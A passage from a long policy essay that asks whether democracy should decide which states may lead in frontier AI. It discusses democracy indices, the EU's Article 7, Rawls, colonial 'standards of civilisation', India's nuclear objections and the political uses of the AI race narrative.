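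All three report that American elections held up in 2024 and that checks on the president weakened in 2025, but they differ on how much this matters. A coalition would have to settle that question in its membership rule. If the rule required members to be liberal democracies under V-Dem's classification, the United States would have qualified on the data for 2024 but not for 2025.

The coalition would need the country that builds most frontier models, so it would probably change the rule. It might require only electoral democracy, but the rule would then no longer cover the checks that had weakened. Those checks are central to Amodei's argument, since he wants courts and legislatures to stop a government from using AI against its own people. The coalition might instead exempt its founders, but India could reasonably ask why it had to meet a standard that America did not.

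A third option is to make joining harder than staying. Suppose newcomers needed 0.7 on the Liberal Democracy Index, and members lost their place only after two years below 0.5. The United States would have qualified in 2024 and could stay at 0.57, while a new applicant with the same score would not yet qualify. The gap would also keep the coalition from reacting to tiny changes in score. France, for example, scored 7.99 on EIU's index in 2024, just below the threshold for a full democracy, and rose back above it in 2025 with no change in its rank.

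All of these scores place the United States far above China, which V-Dem ranks among the least democratic countries in the world. Someone can accept them and still want the more democratic of the two leading AI powers to stay ahead. But a coalition that only required members to be more democratic than China would have to admit nearly every country in the world.

### Whether experts exaggerate the decline

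All three indices depend on people's judgement, which news coverage may influence. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined whether countable indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders get round term limits, show the same worldwide decline as the expert ratings. They found little evidence of a global decline in these indicators over the previous decade, and thought the simplest explanation for the difference was that the experts had become harsher. They could not rule out that governments were now undermining democracy in subtle ways that only experts would notice, but did not think the existing evidence justified that claim.

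V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that countable facts cover too little of what democracy means. For example, an autocrat who controls the television stations can win an election without stuffing ballot boxes. The researchers also argued that choosing and coding the facts takes judgement too, and they found little sign in their own data that the experts had grown more pessimistic.

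V-Dem's model corrects for some experts being stricter than others, but it may not distinguish a real decline in democracy from all the experts becoming more pessimistic at the same time. If that pessimism lowered the scores, a fixed cut-off would exclude countries that had been just above it, even though nothing in them had changed. A rule based on rank, such as admitting the 40 highest scorers, would avoid this, but a country could then lose its place because others had improved.

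V-Dem's principal investigators, including Knutsen, narrowed the disagreement in a 2026 commentary. They found that the quality of elections, in countries that still hold them, has hardly changed on average over the past decade. This fits Little and Meng's results, which rest largely on elections. The decline is mainly in freedom of expression and association, which are harder to quantify. The investigators also think that V-Dem's main report overstates the global trend. The report's wording is sometimes imprecise. For example, it says that American legislative checks lost a third of their value, but its own figures show a loss of 29 per cent.

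Yet they accept the American result. The world's average score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by only 0.002 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. The United States fell by 0.18, 90 times the average drop, which general pessimism among experts cannot explain. Experts on the United States might still have overreacted to Trump in particular. EIU and Freedom House agree with the result, but this is only modest reassurance because their analysts followed the same events.

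Some of the evidence can be counted, however. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He dismissed the inspectors general, the officials who look for waste and abuse, at 17 or more agencies. These numbers are evidence that power has shifted to the president. But they are not enough to determine whether 0.57 is a better estimate than 0.65, and a coalition that excluded countries over such a difference would be relying on more precision than the data have.

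### Ways to choose members

One advantage of an index threshold is that outsiders can check it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, already uses Freedom House's scores, among others, to decide which poor countries can compete for its grants. But the raters would come under great pressure if their scores decided who could buy advanced chips. Governments might lobby them, threaten their funding or harass experts who live in the country they rate, as many of V-Dem's experts do. Some governments would also reject the ratings. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed such ratings as the hypocrisy of self-appointed custodians of the world. The scores also come out late. V-Dem published its assessment of 2025 in March 2026, and AI companies had released several generations of models since the start of 2025.

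Countries could instead declare themselves democracies and sign a list of obligations. This respects their sovereignty and suits a club with little at stake, but China also calls itself a democracy. If membership brought access to chips, nearly every government would sign, and somebody would still have to check whether the declarations were true.

If the founding states choose the members themselves, they can act quickly and consider what each country supplies, but nobody judges whether the founders qualify. The United States chose participants this way for the Summits for Democracy and again for Pax Silica, and critics found its choices hard to reconcile with any single standard.

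A narrower test would be whether a state adopts Amodei's safeguards. Courts, lawmakers or senior commanders would oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through a legal panel that could switch them off, and governments could not use fully autonomous ones at home. Government agencies could no longer buy personal data in bulk from private companies to analyse with AI. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

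These rules concern the dangers that worry Amodei most, and a country such as Singapore could adopt them without changing how it elects its leaders. Amodei presents them as reforms that the United States should consider, and says that current American law permits the bulk purchases he wants to end. If the coalition applied these standards today, the United States, which leads it, would have to pass new laws to qualify.

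A safeguard such as a ban on domestic drone policing does little good if the government ignores the judges who uphold it, and V-Dem's experts judged that the US government became less compliant with court rulings in 2025. The test would therefore work best combined with evidence that a country's courts and legislature can overrule its executive. Autocracies would then find it harder to meet the test with laws they don't enforce, but the disagreements over how to measure those checks would return.

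### What Article 7 shows about members that backslide

The European Union (EU) requires its members to be democracies, and Article 7 of its main treaty sets out a procedure for those that stop behaving like democracies. If the European Parliament agrees, four-fifths of the member governments, not counting the accused, can declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the EU's values. To impose penalties, all the other governments must first agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. A qualified majority can then suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, but the EU cannot expel it.

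The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, after the Polish government had taken over much of the court system. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other, which made unanimity impossible. By the end of 2025, the other governments had held repeated hearings on Hungary but had not voted on the first stage.

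Backsliding also tends to spread to the countries that must act against it. The first stage requires the support of 21 of the other 26 governments, so six can block it. Nord and colleagues list seven EU members where democracy is declining, including Hungary. The governments of the other six could together block action against Hungary.

Withholding money worked somewhat better than Article 7. In December 2022 the EU froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds under a newer rule that needs only a qualified majority. But a year later the Commission released about €10 billion in other frozen money, a day before a summit at which the EU needed Hungary's cooperation over Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had reformed its courts, while critics suspected it had released the money in exchange for that cooperation.

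The procedure did not reverse Poland's democratic decline. Recovery began after the opposition won the 2023 election, and the Commission closed the case in May 2024, although V-Dem still rates Poland below its 2015 level. Nord and colleagues estimate that countries have reversed about 70 per cent of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave. These recoveries favour suspending a member over expelling it, because suspension gives it a reason to recover and an easy way back.

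An AI coalition could improve on Article 7 by letting a qualified majority suspend chip sales or access to models, without a unanimous vote. It could also put those penalties in the founding agreement, before any member has a reason to oppose them. But Hungary's EU partners struggled to discipline it, even though it has only about 2 per cent of the EU's population and receives far more from the EU budget than it pays in. The United States would supply most of the benefits an AI coalition could withhold, so a rule that worked against Hungary might have little effect on Washington.

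## Whether being a democracy gives a state a better claim to build

A coalition that agreed on which states are democracies would still need a reason why democracy should decide who builds frontier AI. Its supporters could give three reasons. An elected government may have its people's authority to build. Democracy may be a sign that a state will use AI with restraint. And people living under autocracies may need someone to protect them from rulers armed with AI.

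These reasons could justify different kinds of lead. A right to lead would allow a state to build frontier AI and try to stay ahead, while leaving others free to do the same. A right to exclude would allow it to stop others from building, for example by pressuring their suppliers, imposing sanctions or sabotaging data centres. A state that held its lead in trust would have to use it for everyone's benefit and answer to them for how it did so.

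All of this assumes that it is acceptable for somebody to build such systems. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that most work on AI ethics takes this for granted and asks only how to build AGI safely. The paper puts the burden of proof on those who want to build AGI, though it does not call for a ban. If they can't meet that burden, showing that democracies would build it better than autocracies is not enough to justify building it.

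### What voters can authorise

Citizens of a democracy can choose and remove their government, while people ruled by the Chinese Communist Party cannot. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept rules on AI as rightful when the rules come from institutions they already recognise, in terms they understand, and with a real chance to challenge decisions. That is a good reason to let each country write its own rules, but it also limits a government's authority abroad, because the US government meets none of these conditions for a Kenyan.

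A democracy's authority to build frontier AI is weak even at home. Truthdig's opinion article *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that AI companies never asked the public whether it wanted their products, and predicts that voters would end the enterprise. It cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. But someone can worry about AI and still want America to stay ahead of China. Congress could also have stopped the companies and did not, which gives them some permission, though less than an explicit vote would.

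A bigger difficulty is that frontier AI also affects people abroad, who have no vote in the state that builds it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. A town's vote to build a factory does not authorise it to poison a river from which the next town drinks. Frontier AI that escaped control could hurt people on every continent. Whoever builds frontier AI also chooses the values it follows, and nobody can prove which values are right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains that giving all affected people a say is meant to make up for that missing proof.

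The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that democracies give people votes according to where they live because neighbours used to affect one another more often, more deeply, in more ways and with more certainty than distant strangers did. In a country as closed as Japan before Commodore Perry's arrival, a national electorate could include nearly everyone the government's decisions affected. But living nearby was only ever a stand-in for being affected, and states can now do a great deal at a distance. Goodin therefore concludes that, under the all-affected principle, foreigners should have a say in policies that significantly affect them.

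He reaches a similar result from the all-subjected principle, which says that people should have a say in the laws that bind them. States apply some laws to foreigners abroad, such as those against counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. American chip controls look like another example, since they cut off sales from TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to Huawei, a Chinese one.

Critics find the all-affected principle hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who can vote. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't be used to set the boundaries of an electorate, which was its original purpose. It also isn't obvious that everyone should have an equal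 say. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider giving more voting weight to people with more at stake.

These problems matter less for frontier AI than for most policies. If a decision could kill or subjugate anyone, everyone is affected, so nobody needs to separate the affected from the unaffected. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the all-affected principle to people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives, and the worst outcomes of frontier AI would meet even that narrow test.

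*Why the all-affected principle is groundless* argues that neither equal relations between people nor fairness can explain why being affected by a decision gives someone a claim to a say in it. A government that accepted this conclusion would still need to justify endangering foreigners without asking them.

An elected government has a better claim than an unelected one, but only to speak for its own citizens. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and even a coalition of every democracy would represent only about a quarter. Autocratic governments can't claim to speak for the rest, because their people haven't authorised them either, so a vote of all 193 governments at the UN would also fall well short of a vote by the people affected.

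### Whether democracy predicts restraint

One could argue, without appealing to consent, that democracies are safer builders because courts, newspapers and opposition parties can expose abuses, and voters can punish them. Whether democracies actually use power with more restraint is an empirical question. But even if they do, a coalition could test each state's conduct directly, as O'Keefe's open club would. Goodin's complaint about proximity applies here too, since being a democracy is a useful stand-in for restraint only until we can measure restraint itself.

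The best evidence of how a state would use a decisive lead appears only once it has one. A weak state may behave well because it has no choice, so a coalition might want to consider a state's regime type as well as its record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of democracies and 30 per cent of autocracies would use a lead with restraint. An accurate test of conduct passes 90 per cent of the restrained states and 20 per cent of the others. A weak test passes 60 per cent of the restrained states and 50 per cent of the others. The chance that a state would show restraint is then:

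| State | After an accurate test | After a weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy that passes | 95% | 83% |
| Democracy that fails | 33% | 76% |
| Autocracy that passes | 66% | 34% |
| Autocracy that fails | 5% | 26% |

An autocracy that passes the accurate test is a much safer bet than a democracy that fails it, but with the weak test the democracy is the safer bet. Regime type is therefore most useful as evidence when inspectors can learn little, as with secret military systems. This is a reason both to improve inspections and to prefer democracies.

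Being the safest builder does not by itself give a state the right to build. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly argues that even if a superintelligence demonstrably produced better policies, that would not establish its right to rule people. Behaving well does not establish a foreign government's right to rule them either.

### Protecting people who have no vote

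Amodei writes that the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does. If AI could make their subjection permanent, they might never become free without outside help. Democracies would then have a reason to act for the sake of people other than their own voters.

But people in China have not authorised Americans to protect them either. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which analyses essays by Amodei and Altman, finds that the essays prominently feature people suffering from disease, poverty and authoritarian rule as beneficiaries. Yet these people have no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable.

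A supporter could reply that rescuers don't always need consent, since a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly agree. People living under censorship can't answer freely either, but it is less certain that they would agree. The chips that run a surveillance system can also help to find new medicines, so withholding them also harms the people the policy is supposed to protect. Some Chinese citizens who dislike the Communist Party may dislike American supremacy even more.

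The doctor must also do no more than the emergency requires. By the same reasoning, democracies could withhold tools of repression and help dissidents, but they would need a further argument to justify military dominance. They would also have to apply the same standard to their friends. If the danger of repression is a reason to keep chips from Beijing, it is also a reason to be careful about selling them to the Gulf monarchies.

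### Rawls and his critics

The American philosopher John Rawls worked out what liberal democracies owe to countries that are not liberal. Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, describes five kinds of society:

- Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies.
- Decent peoples do not give everyone equal political rights, but they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members, for example through associations and groups.
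- Outlaw states refuse to follow reasonable rules, because they are aggressive or systematically violate human rights.
- Burdened societies are too poor or disrupted to build good institutions.
- Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions.

Rawls imagines representatives of liberal peoples agreeing on rules for dealing with one another, without knowing how large or rich their own countries are. He thinks they would agree to keep treaties, respect human rights, leave one another alone and fight only in self-defence. He thinks representatives of decent peoples would accept the same rules. He therefore concludes that liberal peoples should treat decent peoples as equals and not press them to become liberal, but he does not extend this toleration to outlaw states.

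Some liberals think Rawls is too generous in tolerating decent but illiberal peoples. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, points out that a liberal state tolerates illiberal religions but not challenges to liberal politics, and sees no reason for a different standard abroad. In a decent society, a woman might be able to protest against her inferior status only through the male head of her household. Leaving is a poor remedy, because she would have to give up her family and culture, and no other country would have to admit her. *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration* defends Rawls, arguing that decent peoples are owed a justification they can accept.

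Tan separates judging a government from using force against it. In Tan's view, liberal countries may deny a decent society equal standing and offer it trade incentives to reform, but war must meet further tests, such as last resort, proper authorisation and proportionality. Rawls objects even to subsidies that reward countries for becoming more liberal. Amodei's 2024 plan offered benefits in return for help in promoting democracy, so it is closer to Tan's view than to Rawls's.

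### From nuclear weapons to frontier AI

Rawls died in 2002 and did not write about frontier AI, so applying his theory to it is an extrapolation. The closest parallel is a short passage on nuclear weapons. He thought that liberal and decent peoples could ban these weapons among themselves, but that some were needed while outlaw states existed, to deter those states and stop them from getting their own. Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, thinks this suggests that liberal democracies have a conditional right to keep nuclear arms, but notes that Rawls leaves it unclear whether decent peoples have the same right.

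If the passage applied to AI, democracies could build what they needed to deter outlaw states and could keep the most dangerous systems from those states. But Tan names Singapore among the countries whose constitutions come close to Rawls's idea of a decent people, so a coalition that followed Rawls could not exclude Singapore just because V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy. China's standing would likewise depend on its conduct abroad and its respect for human rights, rather than on its elections. Someone who thinks that its repression in Xinjiang systematically violates those rights could class it as an outlaw state.

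Deterrence also requires less than dominance. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against powerful AI. That justifies keeping up with rivals, and perhaps a margin of safety, but his hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, goes well beyond defence.

Doyle thinks Rawls overlooked how nuclear weapons affect the democracies that keep them. He draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who calls these weapons "intrinsically despotic". An intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, so one person has to decide how to respond, and no legislature can hold that person to account beforehand. Deudney accepts that courts, elections and legislatures still restrain the leaders of nuclear states in other matters. AI could do more damage to democracy, because a president could police a city with drones and surveillance but not with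 nuclear missiles.

### If autocracy becomes unacceptable

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also raises the stronger possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable with the industrial revolution. The comparison does not fit his worry that AI will make autocracy work too well.

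His suggestion makes more sense as a moral claim. A bad government is easier to tolerate if its people may one day replace it, and AI could remove that possibility. This would also weaken Rawls's case for tolerating decent peoples, because rulers who no longer need anyone's cooperation have less reason to listen to those they consult. But elected leaders with a drone army could also make themselves impossible to remove, so a democracy that kept such tools might be more dangerous than a monarchy that gave them up.

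Amodei has a narrower proposal that avoids this problem. He wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of powerful AI, and thinks large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda and certain attacks with fully autonomous weapons should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. Someone would still have to enforce these rules, but they would apply to democracies as well as autocracies, so the accused could not complain that the rules covered only one type of government.

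### What each argument would permit

Each argument, if we accept it, supports a different rule:

| Argument | Right to lead | Right to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Yes, as far as the risks fall on the country's own citizens | No, because foreigners have not consented |
| Prediction | For now, until inspectors can test conduct well | Only against states likely to do grave harm, whatever their regime type |
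| Protection | Only if a lead is necessary to protect people | Yes, but only from tools of repression |

Export controls are hard to place in this table. A country can normally decide not to sell its own chips, so a refusal looks like part of a right to lead. But if all the democracies that control the supply chain refuse together, the buyer may be unable to build at all. A joint embargo therefore needs the same stronger justification as a right to exclude.

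Holding the lead in trust would answer some of the objections about consent. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, objects that all humanity will share the risks of superintelligence while the benefits go mainly to the United States, China or both. A trustee could not accept that arrangement, because trustees must manage property for its beneficiaries and account to them. Amodei comes close to this idea when he calls for accountability "for everyone", but his coalition would offer benefits in exchange for support for its foreign policy, and a trustee who set that condition would be breaking the trust.

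A government that took its duty as a trustee seriously would share basic benefits without political conditions, admit foreign inspectors and give people abroad a way to challenge its decisions. Someone would also need the power to remove it as trustee if it abused its position. A court can replace an ordinary trustee, but no court could take frontier AI away from the United States. Colonial powers also called themselves trustees, and the people they ruled had no way to dismiss them.

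## The charge that the criterion repeats colonial patterns

European empires ranked countries by how they ran their affairs and used the ranking to decide which had full legal rights. Critics say that in a coalition of democracies, a few states would similarly set a test they already pass, judge everyone else by it, and give fewer rights to those who fail.

The charge of colonialism depends mainly on what outsiders lose and whether they ever agreed to the test. Setting a test and judging applicants does not by itself make a club colonial. The EU does both, but a country that stays out, such as Norway, keeps the rights it already had.

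### The standard of civilisation

Gerrit Gong reconstructed the nineteenth-century test in a 1984 book. According to Prott's 1987 review of *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society*, its most developed form had five requirements:

- The state protected basic rights such as life, property, trade and religion, especially for foreigners.
- It had a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and some ability to defend itself.
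- It followed international law, and its courts and published laws gave justice to foreigners and citizens alike.
- It kept up permanent diplomatic relations.
- It broadly accepted the customs of "civilised" society, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of widows).

Gong thought the reasoning was circular. Europeans defined civilisation by their own norms and then found that countries with other norms were uncivilised.

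Countries that failed had to accept unequal treaties until the European powers approved of their internal affairs. Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 by threatening to bombard Nanking. That treaty and a supplement the next year fixed China's tariffs at a low level and put British subjects in China under British law. *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia* explains that the powers justified such arrangements by citing China's supposed lack of civilisation.

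James Lorimer, a law professor in Edinburgh, turned the practice into a theory in the 1880s. He divided humanity into civilised, barbarian and savage peoples. *James Lorimer and the Character of Sovereigns* (Simpson, 2016) compares this ranking with Rawls's. Under Lorimer's theory, states he considered only partly civilised got partial recognition, and civilised states could run their own courts there. He also ruled out arbitration between civilised and uncivilised states, because he thought the latter lacked a rational will and would ignore the result, and this left a government with nowhere to dispute its ranking.

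The legal scholar Antony Anghie thinks that such practices shaped international law from the start. His *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* makes colonialism central to that history and argues that Europeans worked out what sovereignty meant partly by deciding who lacked it. *The Evolution of International Law* adds that a "civilising mission" to govern and transform non-European peoples has always driven the law, and that the war on terror continued this mission.

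If he is right, replacing the word "civilisation" with "democracy" would not break the pattern, because the powerful would still be remaking the weak. But a rule with a colonial past may still be just today. The old standard also condemned slavery, and few people would reject that part just because empires promoted it.

### How Japan came to pass the test

American warships under Commodore Perry reached Japan in 1853, and the diplomat Townsend Harris negotiated a commercial treaty five years later. According to *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law* (Shahabuddin, 2019), Harris often cited the law of nations to officials who hardly knew what he was referring to. Under the treaty, Americans in Japan answered to American courts, and Japan could no longer set its own tariffs. Japan also had to give the United States any privilege it gave another power, while the United States promised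 nothing similar in return.

The Japanese government that took power in 1868 set out to meet the Western standard. It adopted a constitution and legal codes modeled on European ones. In the 1880s it held balls and garden parties to help persuade Western powers to revise the treaties. Yukichi Fukuzawa, the most influential Japanese writer of the time, had seen the misery of European colonies in Asia and wanted Japan to learn from the West to stay independent. By 1878 he had little faith in legal argument, and wrote that "a few cannons are worth more than a hundred volumes of international law".

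It is hard to tell whether reform or force did more to change Japan's status. In *The 'Standard of Civilization' in international law* (2018), a summary for Völkerrechtsblog, Shahabuddin writes that the Western powers agreed to renegotiate only after Japan had defeated China in war. But Britain signed a treaty giving up its courts in Japan on 16 July 1894, about a week before the fighting began. Reform must have counted for something, although victory probably helped Japan with the other powers. In 1906 the writer Okakura Kakuzo wrote bitterly that the West had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and called it civilised once it began killing on a large scale in Manchuria.

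Japan could also exploit the test because nobody had defined it clearly. Lai's *Sovereignty and "Civilization"* argues that Japan used the vague language of civilisation to win full membership of international society, while China was slower to see its importance. Japan then used the same language against its neighbours. In 1876 it imposed a treaty on Korea that exempted Japanese residents from Korean courts, and in 1885 Fukuzawa advised his country to treat China and Korea exactly as Westerners did.

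A vague test for AI could have similar effects. If the coalition admitted a rich monarchy with energy to sell and refused a poorer country with a better record, applicants would learn that usefulness mattered more than compliance. Countries that got in would also have a reason to keep their neighbours out, because access to advanced chips is a bigger advantage when rivals lack it.

### Regime type as the modern test

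International law now treats all states as equals in principle. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, Simpson (2004) describes two kinds of exception that have survived alongside this principle since the early nineteenth century. Great powers have special privileges, and the clearest example today is the veto in the UN Security Council. States that the powerful regard as outlaws have fewer rights than others. Simpson calls this second practice "anti-pluralism" because it excludes some types of state from equal membership.

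Simpson had earlier contrasted two liberal views of the world. One, which he named after the UN Charter, defers to each state's sovereignty. The other allows liberal states to override some governments' sovereignty in pursuit of liberal aims. In *The End of the End of History*, Simpson (2016) admits that this contrast was too simple, because the Charter declares sovereignty central but also provides ways around it.

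He also criticises the Concert of Democracies that Ikenberry and Slaughter proposed. They expected Mexico to be a member, and he took this as a sign that they gave more weight to periodic elections than to the violence of its drug war. A test of regime type can therefore be too loose as well as too strict.

Amodei's coalition would make both of Simpson's exceptions. Its founders would have the privileges of great powers because they control the chips, and repressive governments would be treated as outlaws.

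### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

| Feature | Standard of civilisation | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | European powers and the United States | The founding democracies |
| Who judges | The same powers, treaty by treaty | Amodei names no judge, so probably the founders |
| What passing brings | Equal legal status, often after a long delay | Shared chips, benefits and mutual defence, with voting rules still to be settled |
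| What failing costs | Control over courts and tariffs, and sometimes independence | Access to the coalition's chips and benefits |
| Whether outsiders can appeal | No | No procedure so far |

The criterion most resembles colonial practice in who writes the test, who judges and whether outsiders can appeal, but the consequences of failing are much less similar. Britain took existing powers from China, whereas a country that cannot buy Nvidia's chips keeps control of its courts, taxes and territory. It can also look for another supplier, such as the Chinese companies that sell cheap models.

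But the difference would shrink if the coalition went beyond refusing to sell. Sabotaging a country's data centres, for example, would take away something it had built. Refusing to sell could also do much more damage if AI turned out to be as important as Amodei expects. A state that could not defend itself without powerful AI would depend on whoever controlled the supply, even if it remained legally sovereign.

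The United States might fail a strict version of the coalition's test, so the claim that the founders already pass it also needs qualifying. Amodei wants democracies to change too, which the nineteenth-century standard rarely required of the powers that applied it. When Harris signed his treaty with Japan in 1858, slavery was still legal in 15 American states, but nobody proposed setting up foreign courts in those states. If the AI coalition exempted its founders, it would repeat that double standard.

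### Who makes the charge about AI

China objects to political tests. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. India similarly objects to foreign ratings of its democracy.

Scholars who write about AI and colonialism have often criticized companies instead. In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western technology companies were gaining control of Africa's digital infrastructure and importing systems designed for other societies. In "Decolonial AI", published the same year, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued that rich countries also dominate rule-making for AI.

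These papers appeared before Amodei's proposal, but their criticisms apply to parts of it. Under his plan, a country such as Kenya might receive American models on terms it had no part in writing, which is close to Ryan's complaint that developing countries appear only as recipients. Membership with an equal vote would give Kenya some influence over the rules, but it would do less to address Birhane's worry, because Kenya would still depend on foreign companies for the technology.

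### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India's dispute with the nuclear powers shows how an elected government may respond to such exclusion. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, held back for 24 years, and then carried out five more tests in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

Singh argued that restraint had brought India no measurable reward. China had attacked India in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, although its original term was 25 years. Singh thought this made the five recognised arsenals legitimate forever and removed any pressure to disarm. The following year, negotiators of a test-ban treaty added a clause that required India and 43 other states to join before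 the treaty could take effect. According to Singh, China had insisted on the clause.

Singh asked why nuclear deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He noted that much of the world either had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that did, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He called this unequal security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". India would accept universal disarmament or equal security for all, but not a permanent division between countries with this protection and those without it.

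Himal, a South Asian magazine, rejected this defence, arguing that India's security had improved over the previous decade, partly through better relations with China, and that India's own doctrine had called deterrence "abhorrent". If so, the government used a fair complaint about unequal rules to justify weapons it did not need. The tests also kept the division between states with and without nuclear weapons, and India joined those that had them. Pakistan followed with its own tests two weeks later.

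The nuclear rules were harsher than a democracy test in one respect, because a country can become more democratic but can't meet a requirement to have exploded a bomb before 1967. Even so, India was a democracy when it objected to those rules, which weakens the hope that democracies will accept a coalition's limits because they share its values. V-Dem now classifies India as an electoral autocracy, so a strict AI coalition could exclude it again.

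In 2008, at Washington's urging, the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their main restrictions even though it had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption owed much to India's growing strategic value. The restrictions still applied to other countries that hadn't signed, including Pakistan.

### Replies to the charge

Supporters of a democratic test can point out that colonised peoples demanded democracy and empires refused it. Britain never let most Indian adults vote, while independent India's constitution gave all of them that right in 1950. Lorimer declared democracy "impossible" because he thought God had made people unequal. In "Democracy as a Universal Value" (1999), the Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that countries become fit through democracy, and he rejected the old question of whether a country was fit for it.

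This is a good answer to the claim that democracy is a foreign value, but it does not address the complaint about who judges. An Indian voter can value her country's elections and still object to Americans deciding whether those elections are good enough for India to get access to chips.

Another reply is that autocrats use anti-colonial language to protect themselves. China's opposition to "ideological lines" suits a party that its people cannot vote out. Non-Europeans have also ranked other peoples. Shahabuddin describes how imperial China treated its neighbours as barbarians who owed it tribute, and how Japan claimed superiority over Korea long before Perry arrived. But a government can make a valid complaint for selfish reasons. One useful test is whether elected governments make the same complaint, and India has made it about both nuclear weapons and democracy ratings.

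Defenders can also reply that a country can meet the criterion without changing its culture. The nineteenth-century test covered marriage customs and religion, whereas Japan, India, Ghana and Uruguay all hold competitive elections despite their different religions and ways of life. This reply is strongest for Amodei's safeguards, since a ban on mass surveillance leaves most customs unchanged. Holding free elections would be a much bigger change for a Gulf monarchy, because the ruling family would have to give up power. Many of its subjects might welcome the change, but foreigners would still be using their control of a technology to demand it.

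### A design that would answer the charge

Gong ended his book by asking how the world could set common norms without infringing legitimate cultural sovereignty. Prott thought Gong gave little idea where to find the answer. An AI coalition could answer at least the procedural part of the charge.

The founders would take the same published test as everyone else and lose the same benefits if they failed. Newcomers who passed would get equal votes. The coalition would limit each penalty to the specific danger, so a government that misused surveillance technology might lose access to certain chips, but its hospitals could still use medical AI.

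Outsiders would need a panel to appeal to. Lorimer discussed mixed courts, with judges from both "civilised" and "semi-barbarous" states, but he would have let the share from each vary with circumstances. An AI appeals panel could fix the shares in advance so that the founders never had a majority. The United States might refuse to accept the panel's rulings, but without a panel the founders would decide appeals against their own decisions.

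The coalition could also judge conduct in a way that non-democracies might accept. Simpson discusses a suggestion by Isobel Roele, another legal scholar, that international bodies should distinguish states by whether they persistently defy decisions, whatever their system of government. She thought Russia and China would be more likely to support action on that basis. Under an AI agreement, a state might lose access only after it had ignored several warnings about a specific breach.

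Finally, the founders' privileges could expire on a fixed date unless the other members voted to renew them. This would avoid what Singh disliked about the 1995 extension, which left countries without nuclear weapons with less leverage over those that had them. He would probably still object unless the founders accepted the same limits on dangerous AI that they asked of others. Amodei's proposed speed limits for American companies would partly meet this condition, but a lasting lead for the democracies would preserve the inequality that Singh opposed.

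## The charge that the argument serves those who make it

The people who propose a democracy test could gain from it, just as China and India had something to gain by rejecting other countries' tests. If officials in Washington believe that democracy depends on beating China, American AI companies may get lighter regulation, weaker Chinese competitors and more government contracts. The United States may also remain the strongest power, whether or not its lead helps democracy anywhere else.

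One test of the charge against the United States is how it treats other democracies. A government that mainly wanted democracies to lead would welcome Germany or Japan at the frontier. Yet the diffusion rule capped chip sales to Poland, and in June 2026 Washington barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from Anthropic's best models. Officials could give security reasons for both policies, since technology can leak through allies, but neither policy treated other democracies as sharing the lead.

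Anthropic also tends to speak of America's lead when it addresses American politicians. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, gave a Senate subcommittee recommendations to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI". He also urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the best models from every American frontier lab, which would include Anthropic's.

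### How the race story spread in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report the article cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

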